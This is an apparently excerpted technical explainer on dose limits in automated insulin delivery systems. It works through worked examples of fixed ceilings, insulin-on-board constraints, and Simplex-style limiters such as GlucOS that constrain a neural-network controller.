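| Patient type | Highest basal rate (units per hour) | Largest bolus (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 5 |
| Teenager | 5 | 10 |
| Adult | 10 | 17 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 25 |
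| Pregnant | 25 | 60 |

AAPS also has hard limits on insulin on board, which take earlier doses into account.

The bolus limits are partly there to catch typing errors. AAPS's *Preferences*, an older page of the documentation, explains that choosing a category above the patient's real age can lead to an overdose if someone leaves out a decimal point. If a parent types 15 units instead of 1.5, the child's limit reduces the overdose by allowing at most 5 units, though that is still more than three times the intended dose. The adult limit of 17 would allow all 15.

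The adult basal limit has to be high because some adults need several units per hour. It is ten times what the example patient needs, so the lower limits provide most of this patient's protection.

### The OpenAPS caps and the reasons for them

OpenAPS explains why its original algorithm can't give boluses. Pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally have no effective limit on how often boluses can be given, so a program that repeated a bolus command by mistake could deliver a lethal amount of insulin. Repeating a temporary basal command only keeps the same rate running a little longer.

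The highest temporary rate is the smallest of three numbers:

maximum rate = min(pump's maximum, 3 × highest scheduled rate of the day, 4 × current scheduled rate).

For the example patient, whose scheduled rate is 1 unit per hour all day, the ceiling is 3 units per hour, assuming the pump's own maximum is no lower. The factor of four lowers the ceiling only when the current scheduled rate is less than three-quarters of the day's highest. If the scheduled rate drops to 0.5 units per hour overnight, the ceiling falls to 2 units per hour. AAPS uses the same two multipliers by default, so its recommended maximum of four times the highest rate has no effect unless the user changes the multipliers.

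The limit's stated purpose is to ensure that the patient can always recover from too much insulin by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. This is feasible for someone who is awake. At 3 units per hour, the example patient receives 2 unneeded units each hour. If a unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a common figure for adults, 20 grams an hour would offset the excess, which is roughly a small glass of juice. But a sleeping patient can't eat unless an alarm wakes them in time, so OpenAPS goes too far in claiming that eating can completely prevent harm even from the worst malfunction.

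A later version of the algorithm, oref1, does give boluses, because a higher basal rate delivers insulin too slowly after a meal. These "supermicroboluses" are small doses that the software can repeat every five minutes. Each may contain at most one-third of the insulin that the software calculates the patient needs. OpenAPS says it chose this fraction so that if two controllers connect to the same pump and dose at nearly the same moment, they deliver no more than two-thirds of the requirement between them. Before each dose, the software checks the insulin reservoir and the pump's history to make sure it has counted all recent insulin. It also sets the basal rate to zero for long enough that glucose should return to a safe level even if the meal stops digesting.

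### The automatic bolus in Control-IQ

Control-IQ limits each automatic correction bolus to 6 units, and the user can't raise that limit. It gives at most one every 60 minutes, and never within 60 minutes of a manual bolus. Tandem Diabetes Care says the interval helps prevent doses from accumulating before earlier ones have acted. When the user turns on the sleep setting, automatic boluses stop and Control-IQ adjusts only the basal rate.

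The 6-unit cap seldom limits the dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology* (2026) explains that, when forecast glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, the current version calculates a correction down to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it. For the example patient at a forecast of 220, that is 60% of 2.2 units, or 1.3 units. Even at 400 mg/dL, about the highest value a sensor reports, the bolus would be 3.5 units. Only someone with a correction factor of 29 mg/dL per unit or lower would reach 6 units at that level. For the example patient, then, the cap guards against a faulty calculation rather than a false sensor reading.

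The 60-minute interval makes the cap much more useful, because together they limit the rate of delivery as well as the size of each dose. The permitted rate is still high for a person who needs little insulin. A fault that triggered the largest bolus as often as allowed would deliver three of them, or 18 units, in just over two hours. In principle, that is enough to lower the example patient's glucose by 900 mg/dL.

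### How permitted doses add up

Suppose the example patient's ceiling is four times basal, or 4 units per hour, and the controller holds the dose there for three hours when the patient needs only the basal rate. The excess is

(4 − 1) units per hour × 3 hours = 9 units,

which at 50 mg/dL per unit is enough in principle to lower glucose by 450 mg/dL. A patient who starts at 120 has nowhere near that far to fall. Some of the insulin would still be waiting to act after the pump stopped, and at 10 grams per unit the patient would need about 90 grams of carbohydrate to cover it all.

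No single command in those three hours looks dangerous. The pump receives 36 commands, each for a third of a unit. Each dose exceeds the patient's need by a quarter of a unit, enough to lower glucose by 12.5 mg/dL. The limiter works correctly throughout. This can happen whenever the controller keeps commanding too much insulin, for instance because the sensor reads too high. Tandem Diabetes Care warns that the drug hydroxyurea raises sensor readings above the true glucose level and can lead to excess automatic doses. A lost connection is less dangerous because a 30-minute temporary rate expires. The patient would receive at most 1.5 excess units, although that alone could lower glucose by 75 mg/dL.

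A higher ceiling leaves less time to notice excess insulin. Under the adult hard limit in AAPS, 10 units per hour, the same 9 excess units would take one hour to deliver. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, let a network set any rate from 0 to 25 units per hour. At the top of that range, a five-minute step delivers about 2.1 units, and the example patient would have 9 excess units in 23 minutes.

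Their study also shows how a wide range affects the controller's output. The network produces a number a between −1 and 1, and the software converts it to a rate:

rate = 25 × (a + 1) / 2.

An output of zero therefore means 12.5 units per hour. The example patient's basal rate corresponds to −0.92, and rates up to four times basal occupy the lowest 16% of the range. An error of only 0.05 in the output changes the rate by more than 0.6 units per hour.

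Dénes-Fazakas and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 17 sets of patient parameters and tested them on 221 simulated days. On the median day, glucose was in range 86% of the time and never fell below 50 mg/dL. But on a quarter of the days it was below 50 for at least 11% of the time, or more than two and a half hours, and on the worst day for 73%. The researchers report that the network would suddenly give a large amount of insulin from which the virtual patient couldn't recover, mostly in patients of lower body weight. The dose range was the same 25 units for every patient, and a given dose lowers glucose more in a smaller body.

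A ceiling based on each patient's basal rate would have prevented the largest of those sudden doses. It might not have prevented all the lows, because the network's only inputs were the latest glucose reading and the latest dose, which weren't enough to work out how much earlier insulin was still active. The study didn't compare ceilings, so its results can't separate the effect of the large doses from that of the limited inputs. The researchers suggested withholding insulin when glucose is already very low, but that would be too late to affect insulin already under the skin.

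The small boluses in AAPS add up in the same way. By default, each may be no larger than the basal insulin for 30 minutes, which is half a unit for the example patient. Half a unit every five minutes is 6 units per hour, twice the highest basal rate that AAPS would allow this patient. If the user raises the setting to 90 minutes, the highest value the documentation recommends, the total could reach 18 units per hour. AAPS has further checks that would normally stop the sequence much earlier, including a rule that each bolus may cover only half of the calculated requirement. But that rule would continue to allow more insulin if a false reading kept renewing the requirement.

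Some developers have added limits on the total insulin from multiple doses. Diabettech's *Beyond Carb Counting* describes Boost, an experimental variant of AndroidAPS for use without meal announcements. Boost caps the insulin for any one meal and the sum of small boluses over a rolling period. Under a rolling cap, each new dose can be no larger than the amount left after earlier doses in that period.

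Lowering the ceiling on each dose can't achieve the same thing. To keep the example patient's excess below 1 unit over an eight-hour night, the ceiling could be no more than 0.125 units per hour, or 12.5%, above basal. On a day when the patient's needs tripled, that ceiling would leave most of the extra need unmet.

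## Limits that follow glucose and insulin already given

A fixed ceiling let the example patient receive 9 unneeded units in three hours because it did not account for the patient's glucose or earlier doses. With an insulin-on-board limit, the software calculates at each step how much active insulin the current glucose reading justifies, subtracts the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act, and lets the controller add no more than the difference.

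### The insulin-on-board limit step by step

Pumps already used this calculation to help users choose boluses when *Safety constraints in an artificial β-cell* (Ellingsen, 2008) turned it into a limit on a model predictive controller. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) adapted a later version for pregnant women, whose recommended glucose range is narrower, at 63 to 140 mg/dL. Zone model predictive control (zone-MPC) aims to keep glucose within a band instead of at a single value.

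The software starts with the active insulin needed to bring glucose down to target:

required insulin = (glucose − target) / correction factor.

If this is more than the insulin on board, the controller may add the shortfall to the basal dose:

largest dose = basal dose + (required insulin − insulin on board).

Otherwise the largest dose allowed is the basal dose. All doses are per five-minute step, and insulin on board here means active insulin beyond what the basal rate supplies.

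At 220 mg/dL with no insulin on board, the controller may give the example patient up to 2 units above basal, which would bring glucose to 120. At 120 it may give nothing above basal, whatever dose it proposes. In the three hours when the fixed ceiling allowed 9 unneeded units, this limit would have allowed none, as long as the sensor was right.

Rearranging the formula shows what the limit does. The controller may add insulin above basal only while

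glucose − correction factor × (insulin on board + added insulin) ≥ target.

The left side is a crude forecast of where glucose will settle once all the active insulin has worked, assuming no food, no exercise and a correct basal rate. It is useful because it covers several hours. The pregnancy controller's own forecast covers only 45 minutes. By then, a dose that acts over four hours has had about a fifth of its effect, so that forecast would include little of the harm from an excessive dose.

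The forecast's accuracy depends on the correction factor. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 75 mg/dL instead of the assumed 50, the 2 units permitted at 220 mg/dL will lower it to 70.

### The day and night ceilings

The pregnancy controller also has a ceiling that does not depend on insulin on board, and the lower of the two limits applies. During the day, this ceiling is four times the basal rate, or 4 units per hour for the example patient.

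The published equation gives the night ceiling as 1, without a unit. The other quantities in the equation are in units of insulin per step, which would make the ceiling 12 units per hour. That would be three times the example patient's daytime ceiling, which seems strange to allow during sleep. If the 1 means one times basal, the controller could never exceed basal overnight. That would be safer, but it fits poorly with the tight overnight target of 80 to 100 mg/dL. Anyone reimplementing the controller would need to ask its developers which meaning is correct.

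An earlier patent from the same research group, *Daily periodic target-zone modulation in the model predictive control problem* (Doyle, Dassau and Gondhalekar, 2019), describes the limit more clearly. It set the night ceiling at 1.5 times basal from 10 pm to 5 am, and only the pump's maximum applied by day. The controller also raised its target glucose band to 110–220 mg/dL at night, because a sleeping patient may not notice low glucose or hear an alarm.

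In simulations of 100 virtual patients, a version with the same target band all day gave about 15% more insulin at night than the patent's version. With the patent's version, however, one virtual patient's glucose stayed very high overnight, and the controller gave large doses from around 5 am, as the ceiling lifted and the target began to fall. That patient received slightly more insulin over the whole day than with the constant band, so a limit that changes with the time of day can sometimes delay insulin rather than reduce it.

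The night ceiling would still allow the example patient half a unit per hour above basal, or 3.5 extra units over the seven hours. That could in principle lower glucose by 175 mg/dL, so the ceiling does not replace a limit based on insulin on board.

### How well the limit works in simulation

Ozaslan's team tested the pregnancy controller on ten virtual adults eating three 40-gram meals a day. The 13 scenarios varied insulin sensitivity, starting glucose, the accuracy of the patients' settings and the timing of meal boluses. On average, the patients spent 80.8% of the time in the pregnancy range, compared with 70.6% with the group's standard controller. The abstract gives 3.5% for time below range, but this looks like a mistake, since the results for the 13 scenarios average about 0.8%.

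In the most difficult scenario for hypoglycemia, glucose started at 60 mg/dL, patients were 25% more sensitive to insulin than usual, and their settings called for too much insulin. Patients spent 6.8% of the time below 63 mg/dL with the pregnancy controller and 4.0% with the standard one, against a recommended maximum of 4%. Both controllers used an insulin-on-board limit, so the comparison shows how far such a limit can fail when the patient's settings are wrong, but not how much it helps.

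Ellingsen compared a controller with and without the limit in simulation. The limit cut time in hypoglycemia from 14.4% to 1.5% without significantly increasing time with high glucose. The best results came from a controller that dropped the optimizer and dosed for meals using the limit's arithmetic alone, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the arithmetic. Ellingsen also cautioned that the limit makes a controller dose much as a careful patient would, which may not be the most effective way to control glucose.

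Hu and Li (2015), in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, found a similar benefit with a proportional-integral-derivative controller. In a simulated patient who ate three meals, the lowest glucose was 72.6 mg/dL with a cap on insulin on board and 41.8 without it. The highest was about the same, at 215 with the cap and 211 without. When the researchers varied the patient's insulin sensitivity by half in each direction, the lowest values were 70.2 with the cap and 35.6 without.

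In the pregnancy controller, the insulin-on-board limit applies to the controller's own doses but not to boluses for meals the user announces. The software calculates a meal bolus from the carbohydrates and may add a correction of up to 2 units, at most once every two hours. The bolus then counts as insulin on board and limits the controller's later doses. If the user enters 90 grams instead of 30, the limit won't reduce the bolus, but it will stop the controller from adding more insulin.

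### Estimating the insulin still to act

No sensor measures insulin on board. The software estimates it from the record of past doses and a decay curve, which gives the fraction of a dose still to act after a given time. Hu and Li represent the curve with two compartments. Insulin enters the first, passes into the second and then leaves:

dC₁/dt = u − kC₁

dC₂/dt = k(C₁ − C₂)

insulin on board = C₁ + C₂.

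Here u is the rate of delivery, and k determines the speed of decay. For a single bolus, the fraction left after t minutes is (1 + kt)e^(−kt). A user or clinician chooses the duration of insulin action, usually from two to eight hours, and the software sets k so that about 5% of the dose remains at the end of that time.

| Time since the bolus | Left on a 3-hour curve | Left on a 4-hour curve | Left on a 5-hour curve |
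|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 54% | 67% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 32% | 42% |
| 3 hours | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A curve that is too short makes the software underestimate how much insulin is still active. Suppose the example patient took 4 units two hours ago, and glucose is now 220 mg/dL. If insulin acts for five hours in this patient, 1.7 units are still active, and the controller should add only 0.3 units. On a three-hour curve, the software counts 0.7 units as active and permits 1.3 more. The extra insulin, nearly 1 unit, would lower glucose by 47 mg/dL more than intended. A curve that is too long makes the software overestimate active insulin, which leaves glucose high.

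Errors of this size are plausible. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2022) cites variation in insulin absorption of 10–30% within one person and 20–50% between people. According to the paper, clinicians and pump users also often choose an unsuitable duration because they misunderstand what the setting means.

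Developers may also shorten the curve deliberately. Ozaslan's team cut the curve for meal boluses from four hours to three so that the controller could respond sooner to high glucose after eating. As a result, two hours after a 4-unit bolus, the controller can add almost 0.6 units more. The shorter curve may have contributed to the extra hypoglycemia in the most difficult scenario, but the team changed several other settings at the same time.

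Insulin on board can also be negative. If the pump has recently delivered less than basal, the patient will soon have less active insulin than usual, and glucose will tend to rise. Ellingsen found that a limit ignoring this would block the small extra dose needed as glucose returned to target. Counting the missing insulin as negative insulin on board permits that dose.

The limit applies to the insulin active at any one time, so the total over a night can exceed it. As the estimate of active insulin falls, the controller can deliver more. If the example patient's reading stayed at 220 for three hours, a four-hour curve and a ceiling of four times basal would together permit about 4.6 units above basal. That is half of what the ceiling alone permits, but still more than twice the 2 units that the reading first justified. A patient whose glucose really stays at 220 probably needs the extra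 insulin, but one with a stuck sensor does not.

### Raising the target instead of cutting the dose

Engineers can also enforce an insulin-on-board limit indirectly, by raising the glucose target so that the controller gives less insulin. Revert and colleagues introduced this approach, using a component they call SAFE, in *Safety auxiliary feedback element for the artificial pancreas in type 1 diabetes* (2013).

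If the example patient's glucose is 220 and the target is 120, the usual correction is 2 units. Raising the target to 200 reduces the correction to 0.4 units. Raising it above 220 makes the controller deliver less than basal.

Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, describe how SAFE decides when to act. At each moment it calculates

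σ = (insulin on board − limit) + τ × (rate of change of that difference),

where τ is a time chosen by the designer. SAFE raises the target whenever σ is above zero, and a filter smooths the change. Because of the second term, it can act before insulin on board reaches the limit. With a limit of 2 units and a τ of 20 minutes, it would start at 1.4 units if the estimate was rising by 0.03 units per minute.

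SAFE works with any controller that has an adjustable target and gives less insulin when the target rises. Ahmad and colleagues' system has a conventional controller and a learned bolus calculator, and they used a layer of this type around the conventional controller. A learned controller that takes only past glucose readings has no target to raise. A faulty controller might not respond to the new target, or might respond wrongly, so SAFE can't guarantee a maximum dose by itself. A design that depends on it still needs a limiter after the controller.

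### Separate limits for meals and fasting

SAFE requires a maximum for insulin on board. In an early clinical trial, 20 adults each had a single limit, calculated for a 60-gram meal. They spent less time with high glucose than on their usual pump treatment, without a higher risk of hypoglycemia. But a limit that suits the hours after a meal is too high for the night, so Bertachi's team replaced the single limit with rules that change it over the course of the day.

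When the patient is fasting, the limit on insulin on board, which here includes basal insulin, is 1.3 times what the basal rate alone would produce by day and 1.1 times from 11 pm to 6 am. On a four-hour curve, the example patient's basal rate keeps about 1.7 units active, so the limit is 2.2 units by day and 1.9 at night. Over a long period, the controller can exceed the basal rate by no more than 30% by day and 10% at night. This protects a sleeping patient well but, like a very low fixed ceiling, allows too little insulin when illness sharply raises the need for it.

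The rules allow more insulin after an announced meal. The user receives the usual bolus plus one minute's worth of upcoming basal insulin for each gram of carbohydrate. This takes insulin on board over the limit, and SAFE stops further delivery. The software then waits 1.5 minutes per gram before checking glucose. If the reading is still above a set threshold, the limit rises to the current insulin on board, unless the fasting limit is higher. The limit stays there until glucose falls back to the threshold.

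For a 60-gram meal, the example patient would receive 6 units for the food and 1 for the next hour's basal. After 90 minutes, about 3.9 units would still be active. If glucose was still high, the controller could replace insulin as it was used but couldn't raise the active amount above 3.9 units. The daytime fasting limit is 2.2 units.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulator's adult patients. They varied insulin sensitivity by up to 30% over the day and changed the speed of insulin and meal absorption after each meal. One test compared the rules with the old fixed value over seven days of 60-gram meals, and another ran for 45 days with meals of 40 to 120 grams. The most realistic test lasted 14 days, with three meals a day and errors of up to 15% in the carbohydrate counts. The rules reduced the time patients spent in hypoglycemia.

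Exercise can also change the limit's effect, because insulin lowers glucose more during activity. Licini (2026) describes a controller that raises its target band before, during and after announced exercise. Its insulin-on-board limit relaxes when the user announces a meal and tightens again afterwards.

### When the patient's response to insulin varies

All these limits rely on one decay curve. The interval safety layer from Villa-Tamayo and colleagues instead uses a range of curves, varying the decay constant k by 30% in each direction and calculating the resulting highest and lowest insulin on board. Two hours after a 4-unit bolus, a four-hour curve gives an estimate of 1.3 units, with a range of 0.8 to 2.1 units. The range widens and narrows over time, so taking the single estimate plus or minus 30% would not reproduce it.

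The layer sets the limit within this range using the current glucose, its trend, and an estimate of how far the patient's response has departed from the controller's model. The limit can move toward the top of the range when insulin seems to be working poorly, and toward the bottom when a low seems likely. The layer then multiplies the controller's dose by a number between 0 and 1 to keep insulin on board within the limit.

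The test used ten virtual adults, with sensor noise and random daily changes in their response to insulin. The adults spent 92.7% of the time in the normal range with the layer and 83.8% without it, and time in hypoglycemia fell from 2.1% to zero. These gains are large, but the researchers had already fitted the controller's model and the decay constant to each virtual patient, whereas a new user's pump would start with a poorer fit. An adaptive limit can also adapt to the wrong cause, because a sensor that reads too high looks much like insulin that has stopped working.

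### Stopping delivery when glucose is low

Low-glucose suspension sets the largest permitted dose to zero when the glucose reading falls below a threshold or, in the predictive form, is forecast to. Thabit and Hovorka distinguish pumps that only suspend delivery from closed-loop systems, which can also raise delivery above the preset amount.

Suspending insulin takes effect slowly. On a four-hour curve, stopping the example patient's basal insulin leaves glucose only about 1 mg/dL higher after half an hour than it would have been, 7 mg/dL higher after one hour, and 32 mg/dL higher after two. Because of this delay, someone already at 70 mg/dL and falling needs sugar.

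A system that forecasts glucose can suspend insulin before glucose is low. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, it will reach 70 in 20 minutes. A system that extends the trend for 30 minutes would forecast 50 and stop delivery immediately, 20 minutes sooner than one that waits for 70. For the example patient on basal insulin, stopping 20 minutes sooner withholds a third of a unit, which would have lowered glucose by 17 mg/dL. If the controller was delivering four times basal, it withholds 1.3 units, which would have lowered glucose by 67 mg/dL. Suspension therefore helps most when it interrupts a large dose, and an insulin-on-board limit should make that situation rarer.

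### The tail-risk controller

A controller can also choose more cautious doses before any limit applies. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses neural networks trained to forecast glucose from past readings and doses. At each step, the controller compares possible series of doses for the next hour. It simulates each series 12 times with different random errors, such as sensor noise or missing readings, and gives extra weight to the worst fifth of the outcomes. It also penalizes series on which five separately trained forecasting models disagree.

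In ten virtual patients, this reduced the time below 70 mg/dL to 3.8%, from 6.1% with a controller that used only the average outcome. The researchers gave no margins of error. The average of 3.8% meets the recommended limit of 4%, but the worst-affected fifth spent 11.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or 2.6 hours a day.

A separate safety layer restricted each dose to between 0 and 3 units and kept it within 0.75 units of the previous dose. These limits are loose for someone like the example patient. Starting from the basal dose, the controller could deliver 7.75 units in four steps, enough in principle to lower glucose by almost 390 mg/dL.

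The rule on changes can also force the pump to deliver insulin when the controller proposes none. If the last dose was 3 units and the controller now proposes zero each time, the layer raises the next three doses to 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units. The patient receives 4.5 units that the controller didn't propose. Applying the rule only to increases would avoid this, and insulin doses don't need to fall gradually.

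The layer changed every dose that the controller proposed, by an average of 1.665 units, so the results reflect the layer as much as the controller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the limits were too tight, the proposals too aggressive, or both. The planning method may have contributed, because the software applied the limits to each candidate dose before scoring it. As with a network trained on clipped doses, lowering an excessive proposal to the limit would not have improved its score.

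Limits based on each patient's insulin sensitivity worked somewhat better. With these limits, the layer changed 72% of doses, by an average of 0.86 units, and time below 70 fell from 3.8% to 3.2%. Time in range rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.4%, so the reduction in low glucose did not lead to more high glucose.

### When readings are missing

Missing readings caused the most harm in Zhang's tests. When 5% of readings were missing at random, average time below 70 mg/dL rose to 9.2%. For the worst-affected fifth of patients it reached 37.4%, or about nine hours a day. Average time in range fell only from 77.6% to 72.3%, so anyone checking that figure alone would have had little warning. The researchers say the controller needs an explicit rule for missing readings, among other improvements.

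The Omnipod 5 lowers its limit on insulin delivery when it lacks sensor data. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, the system enters a mode called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without sensor data, and also while a new sensor warms up. In this mode, the user receives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

For the example patient, the mode would cap delivery at 1 unit per hour. If a controller held delivery at four times basal for the 20 minutes before the mode begins, it would give 1 unit above basal without a new reading to justify it. Even the preset basal rate could be too much if glucose was already low when the signal failed, so it matters that the rule sets a maximum and lets the system give less.

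A 20-minute rule would do little about the scattered gaps in Zhang's test. Twenty minutes is four readings, and if each reading has a 5% chance of being missing, four in a row would be missing only about once every year and a half. Short gaps need a limit that tightens sooner. In a design by Licini, Alves Santos and colleagues (2026), the controller's safety margins depend on the software's confidence in its estimate of the patient's state, so the limits can tighten as that confidence falls.

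## Checking a learned controller against a simpler one

The limits described so far come from short formulas with a few inputs, such as the patient's basal rate or an estimate of insulin on board. A limiter can also contain a complete second controller that calculates its own dose from the same readings and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The limiter then either switches to that dose when the learned controller's proposal looks unsafe, or keeps the two doses within a set distance of each other.

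### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the general form of this design in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when needed. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A second complex controller would be a poor backup because, as Foo summarizes the argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability comes from a simple, dependable core rather than from two different programs.

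*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small checker confirms that it has only rearranged the list and that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even when the fast program is wrong.

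An insulin dose is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell at the time whether 1.3 units is the right amount. Simplex uses a weaker test for such cases. It allows any command as long as the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler controller, taken from the older 747, can handle.

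The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the code that switches between them. The simple controller must also run on time and work correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed could occur. Engineers also need to know which states the simple controller can recover from, so that the switch happens before the system leaves those states.

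Recovery is the hardest requirement for an insulin pump to meet, because the most the simple controller can do is stop insulin delivery. Suppose the example patient is at 120 mg/dL when the learned controller gives too much insulin, and the simple controller immediately stops the pump. With a four-hour insulin curve, no food and a correct basal rate, glucose stays above 70 mg/dL only if the excess was no more than about 2.4 units. After a larger overdose, switching to the simple controller is too late to keep glucose above 70, however good that controller is.

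Engineers often prove that a controller can recover by finding a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that keeps shrinking while the controller runs. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such functions are not easy to find for systems with learned controllers. This is a good reason to prove recovery for the simpler controller instead.

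Even without a learned component, a proof about glucose itself needs strong assumptions. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its controller keeps glucose within a chosen range without knowing when the patient eats. The proof assumes known bounds on the patient's physiology, on how fast a meal can raise glucose, and on the error in estimating insulin in the body. It also requires that the body's own tendency to raise glucose outweighs the effect of the insulin still acting at the lower glucose limit, because the pump can't remove insulin.

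The proof assumes that errors never exceed three standard deviations. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one in 370 would exceed that bound, or about three every four days with a reading every five minutes. A limit on the dose alone requires no assumptions about these errors, but it guarantees much less about the patient's glucose.

### How GlucOS limits the network's lead

Venugopalan and colleagues adapted Simplex for GlucOS, their experimental insulin system. Every five minutes, two controllers each calculate a dose. One is a reactive proportional-integral-derivative controller, which responds only to what the sensor readings and dosing history already show, and the other is a neural network designed to anticipate meals. The network is supposed to control the pump most of the time, while the reactive controller provides a baseline.

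The design relies on the observation that all correct controllers deliver about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's background glucose determine how much the patient needs. What a good network changes is the timing. GlucOS therefore treats its extra insulin as an advance, and keeps a running account:

lead = sum over the past three hours of (delivered dose − reactive controller's dose).

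The pump delivers the network's dose as long as the network's lead over the reactive controller is no more than three hours' worth of basal insulin. Once the lead reaches that limit, the limiter cuts the dose to fit within bounds around the reactive controller's dose. For the example patient, the largest allowed lead is 3 units, enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate needs about 6 units, so the network could deliver half of that before the reactive controller responded.

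If the network predicts a meal that doesn't come, the reactive controller reduces delivery, and the body's background glucose should use up the advance over the next three hours. But the insulin may act faster than that glucose appears. Suppose the network used all 3 units at once at 120 mg/dL, and the pump then delivered nothing for three hours. On a four-hour curve, the example patient's glucose would fall to about 50 mg/dL after two hours before it recovered. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction might cause low glucose. The limit makes such a low less severe but doesn't rule it out.

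The limit is still much tighter than a fixed ceiling of four times basal, which allowed the same patient 9 unneeded units in three hours. It also prevents a steady build-up overnight. When glucose is low and the reactive controller's dose is zero, the network can deliver at most 3 units in any three hours, no more than the patient's normal basal insulin. But the permitted lead, like a ceiling set as a multiple of basal, doubles if someone enters twice the correct basal rate, and the reactive controller may start from the same wrong setting.

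### GlucOS in simulation and in use

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 virtual patients. The network alone controlled glucose better than the reactive controller, and the limit preserved most of that improvement in adults and children.

| Time in range | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive controller alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Network alone | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.60% |
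| Network with limiter | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

Across all the patients, the limiter lowered the result of a correctly working network by 1.6 percentage points, or 23 minutes a day. But in adolescents it removed nearly all of the network's advantage. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps adolescents more often needed a lead of more than three hours of basal insulin.

When a faulty network gave tenfold doses, time in range fell from 88.44% to zero without the limiter, but only to 78.22% with it. That is still about an hour a day less than the reactive controller achieved by itself, so the faulty network did some harm within the lead the limiter allowed. The paper's goal for time below 70 mg/dL is less than 4%, but it doesn't report how much of the nearly 22% of time out of range in this test was below that level.

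A tenfold error is also easy for a limiter to handle, because the network uses up its lead almost immediately. The researchers chose extreme errors because they do the most damage, and say subtler ones are possible. A network that was usually right but took its full lead at the wrong moments might look normal for weeks.

One person with type 1 diabetes has used the full system since November 2023, at first with only the reactive controller. The paper reports on a week with the network in early 2024. The two controllers issued the same command 33.0% of the time. When they differed, GlucOS used the network's command (39.9% of the total time) or the reactive controller's (27.1%), so it chose the reactive controller's in about two-fifths of disagreements.

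During that week the user spent 97.2% of the time in range and none below 70 mg/dL. In the preceding two months with the reactive controller, the user spent 96.3% of the time in range and 0.67% below 70 mg/dL. Venugopalan and colleagues consider the division between the controllers a suitable balance. It might also mean that the network was often too aggressive, and one week of data from one person with excellent control isn't enough to tell which.

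The system largely met Sha's requirement that the simple component run on time. On the user's phone, the safety calculations took 0.019 seconds on average and the network took 2.2 seconds. Over the whole period of use, 96.5% of the five-minute cycles finished successfully.

### Comparing the expected glucose with the observed glucose

The reactive controller and the network can both be wrong if the patient's response to insulin changes. Exercise is a common cause, since active muscles take up glucose without needing insulin. GlucOS therefore uses recent readings and doses to calculate how much the patient's glucose level should have changed, and compares that with the change the sensor measured.

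If glucose falls faster than the software expected, but by less than 30 mg/dL per hour, the software raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the gap reaches 30, it stops insulin until the gap narrows. For example, a fall of 55 mg/dL in an hour when the software expected 20 would stop delivery. After two hours with a gap that large, the system alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

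For 9.0% of the 90 days, the user's glucose fell at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected. Forty-nine episodes lasted half an hour or longer, but even the longest, at 65 minutes, was too short for the system to hand over to manual dosing. The researchers reviewed the most recent week with the user and found five of these longer episodes, all during exercise. The check seems to detect a real change in the body, though it can act only after glucose has started to fall too fast.

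GlucOS also warns the user when the recent trend would take glucose below 70 mg/dL within 15 minutes. Six students used these warnings for two months alongside their normal sensor alarms, and their average time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students paying closer attention.

### Nine bugs outside the dosing algorithm

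The reactive controller can protect the patient only if its own code is correct. Venugopalan and colleagues rewrote critical parts of GlucOS in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about code. They found and fixed nine bugs, all in parts outside the core algorithms that had seemed less important, such as the user settings. These bugs still affected the core algorithms in subtle ways.

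Verifying only the limiter is not enough to ensure safe dosing, because a correct limit calculation can still return a dangerous dose if another part of the program passes it the wrong basal rate. The central dosing function in GlucOS is 25 lines long, but the system's safety depends on about 5,100 lines of code.

The proofs apply to the Dafny version, but the phone runs a translation in another language. Dafny couldn't generate this translation automatically, so the researchers wrote it by hand, nearly line by line, and tested each function. To prove results about the patient's actual glucose, they also had to assume that sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

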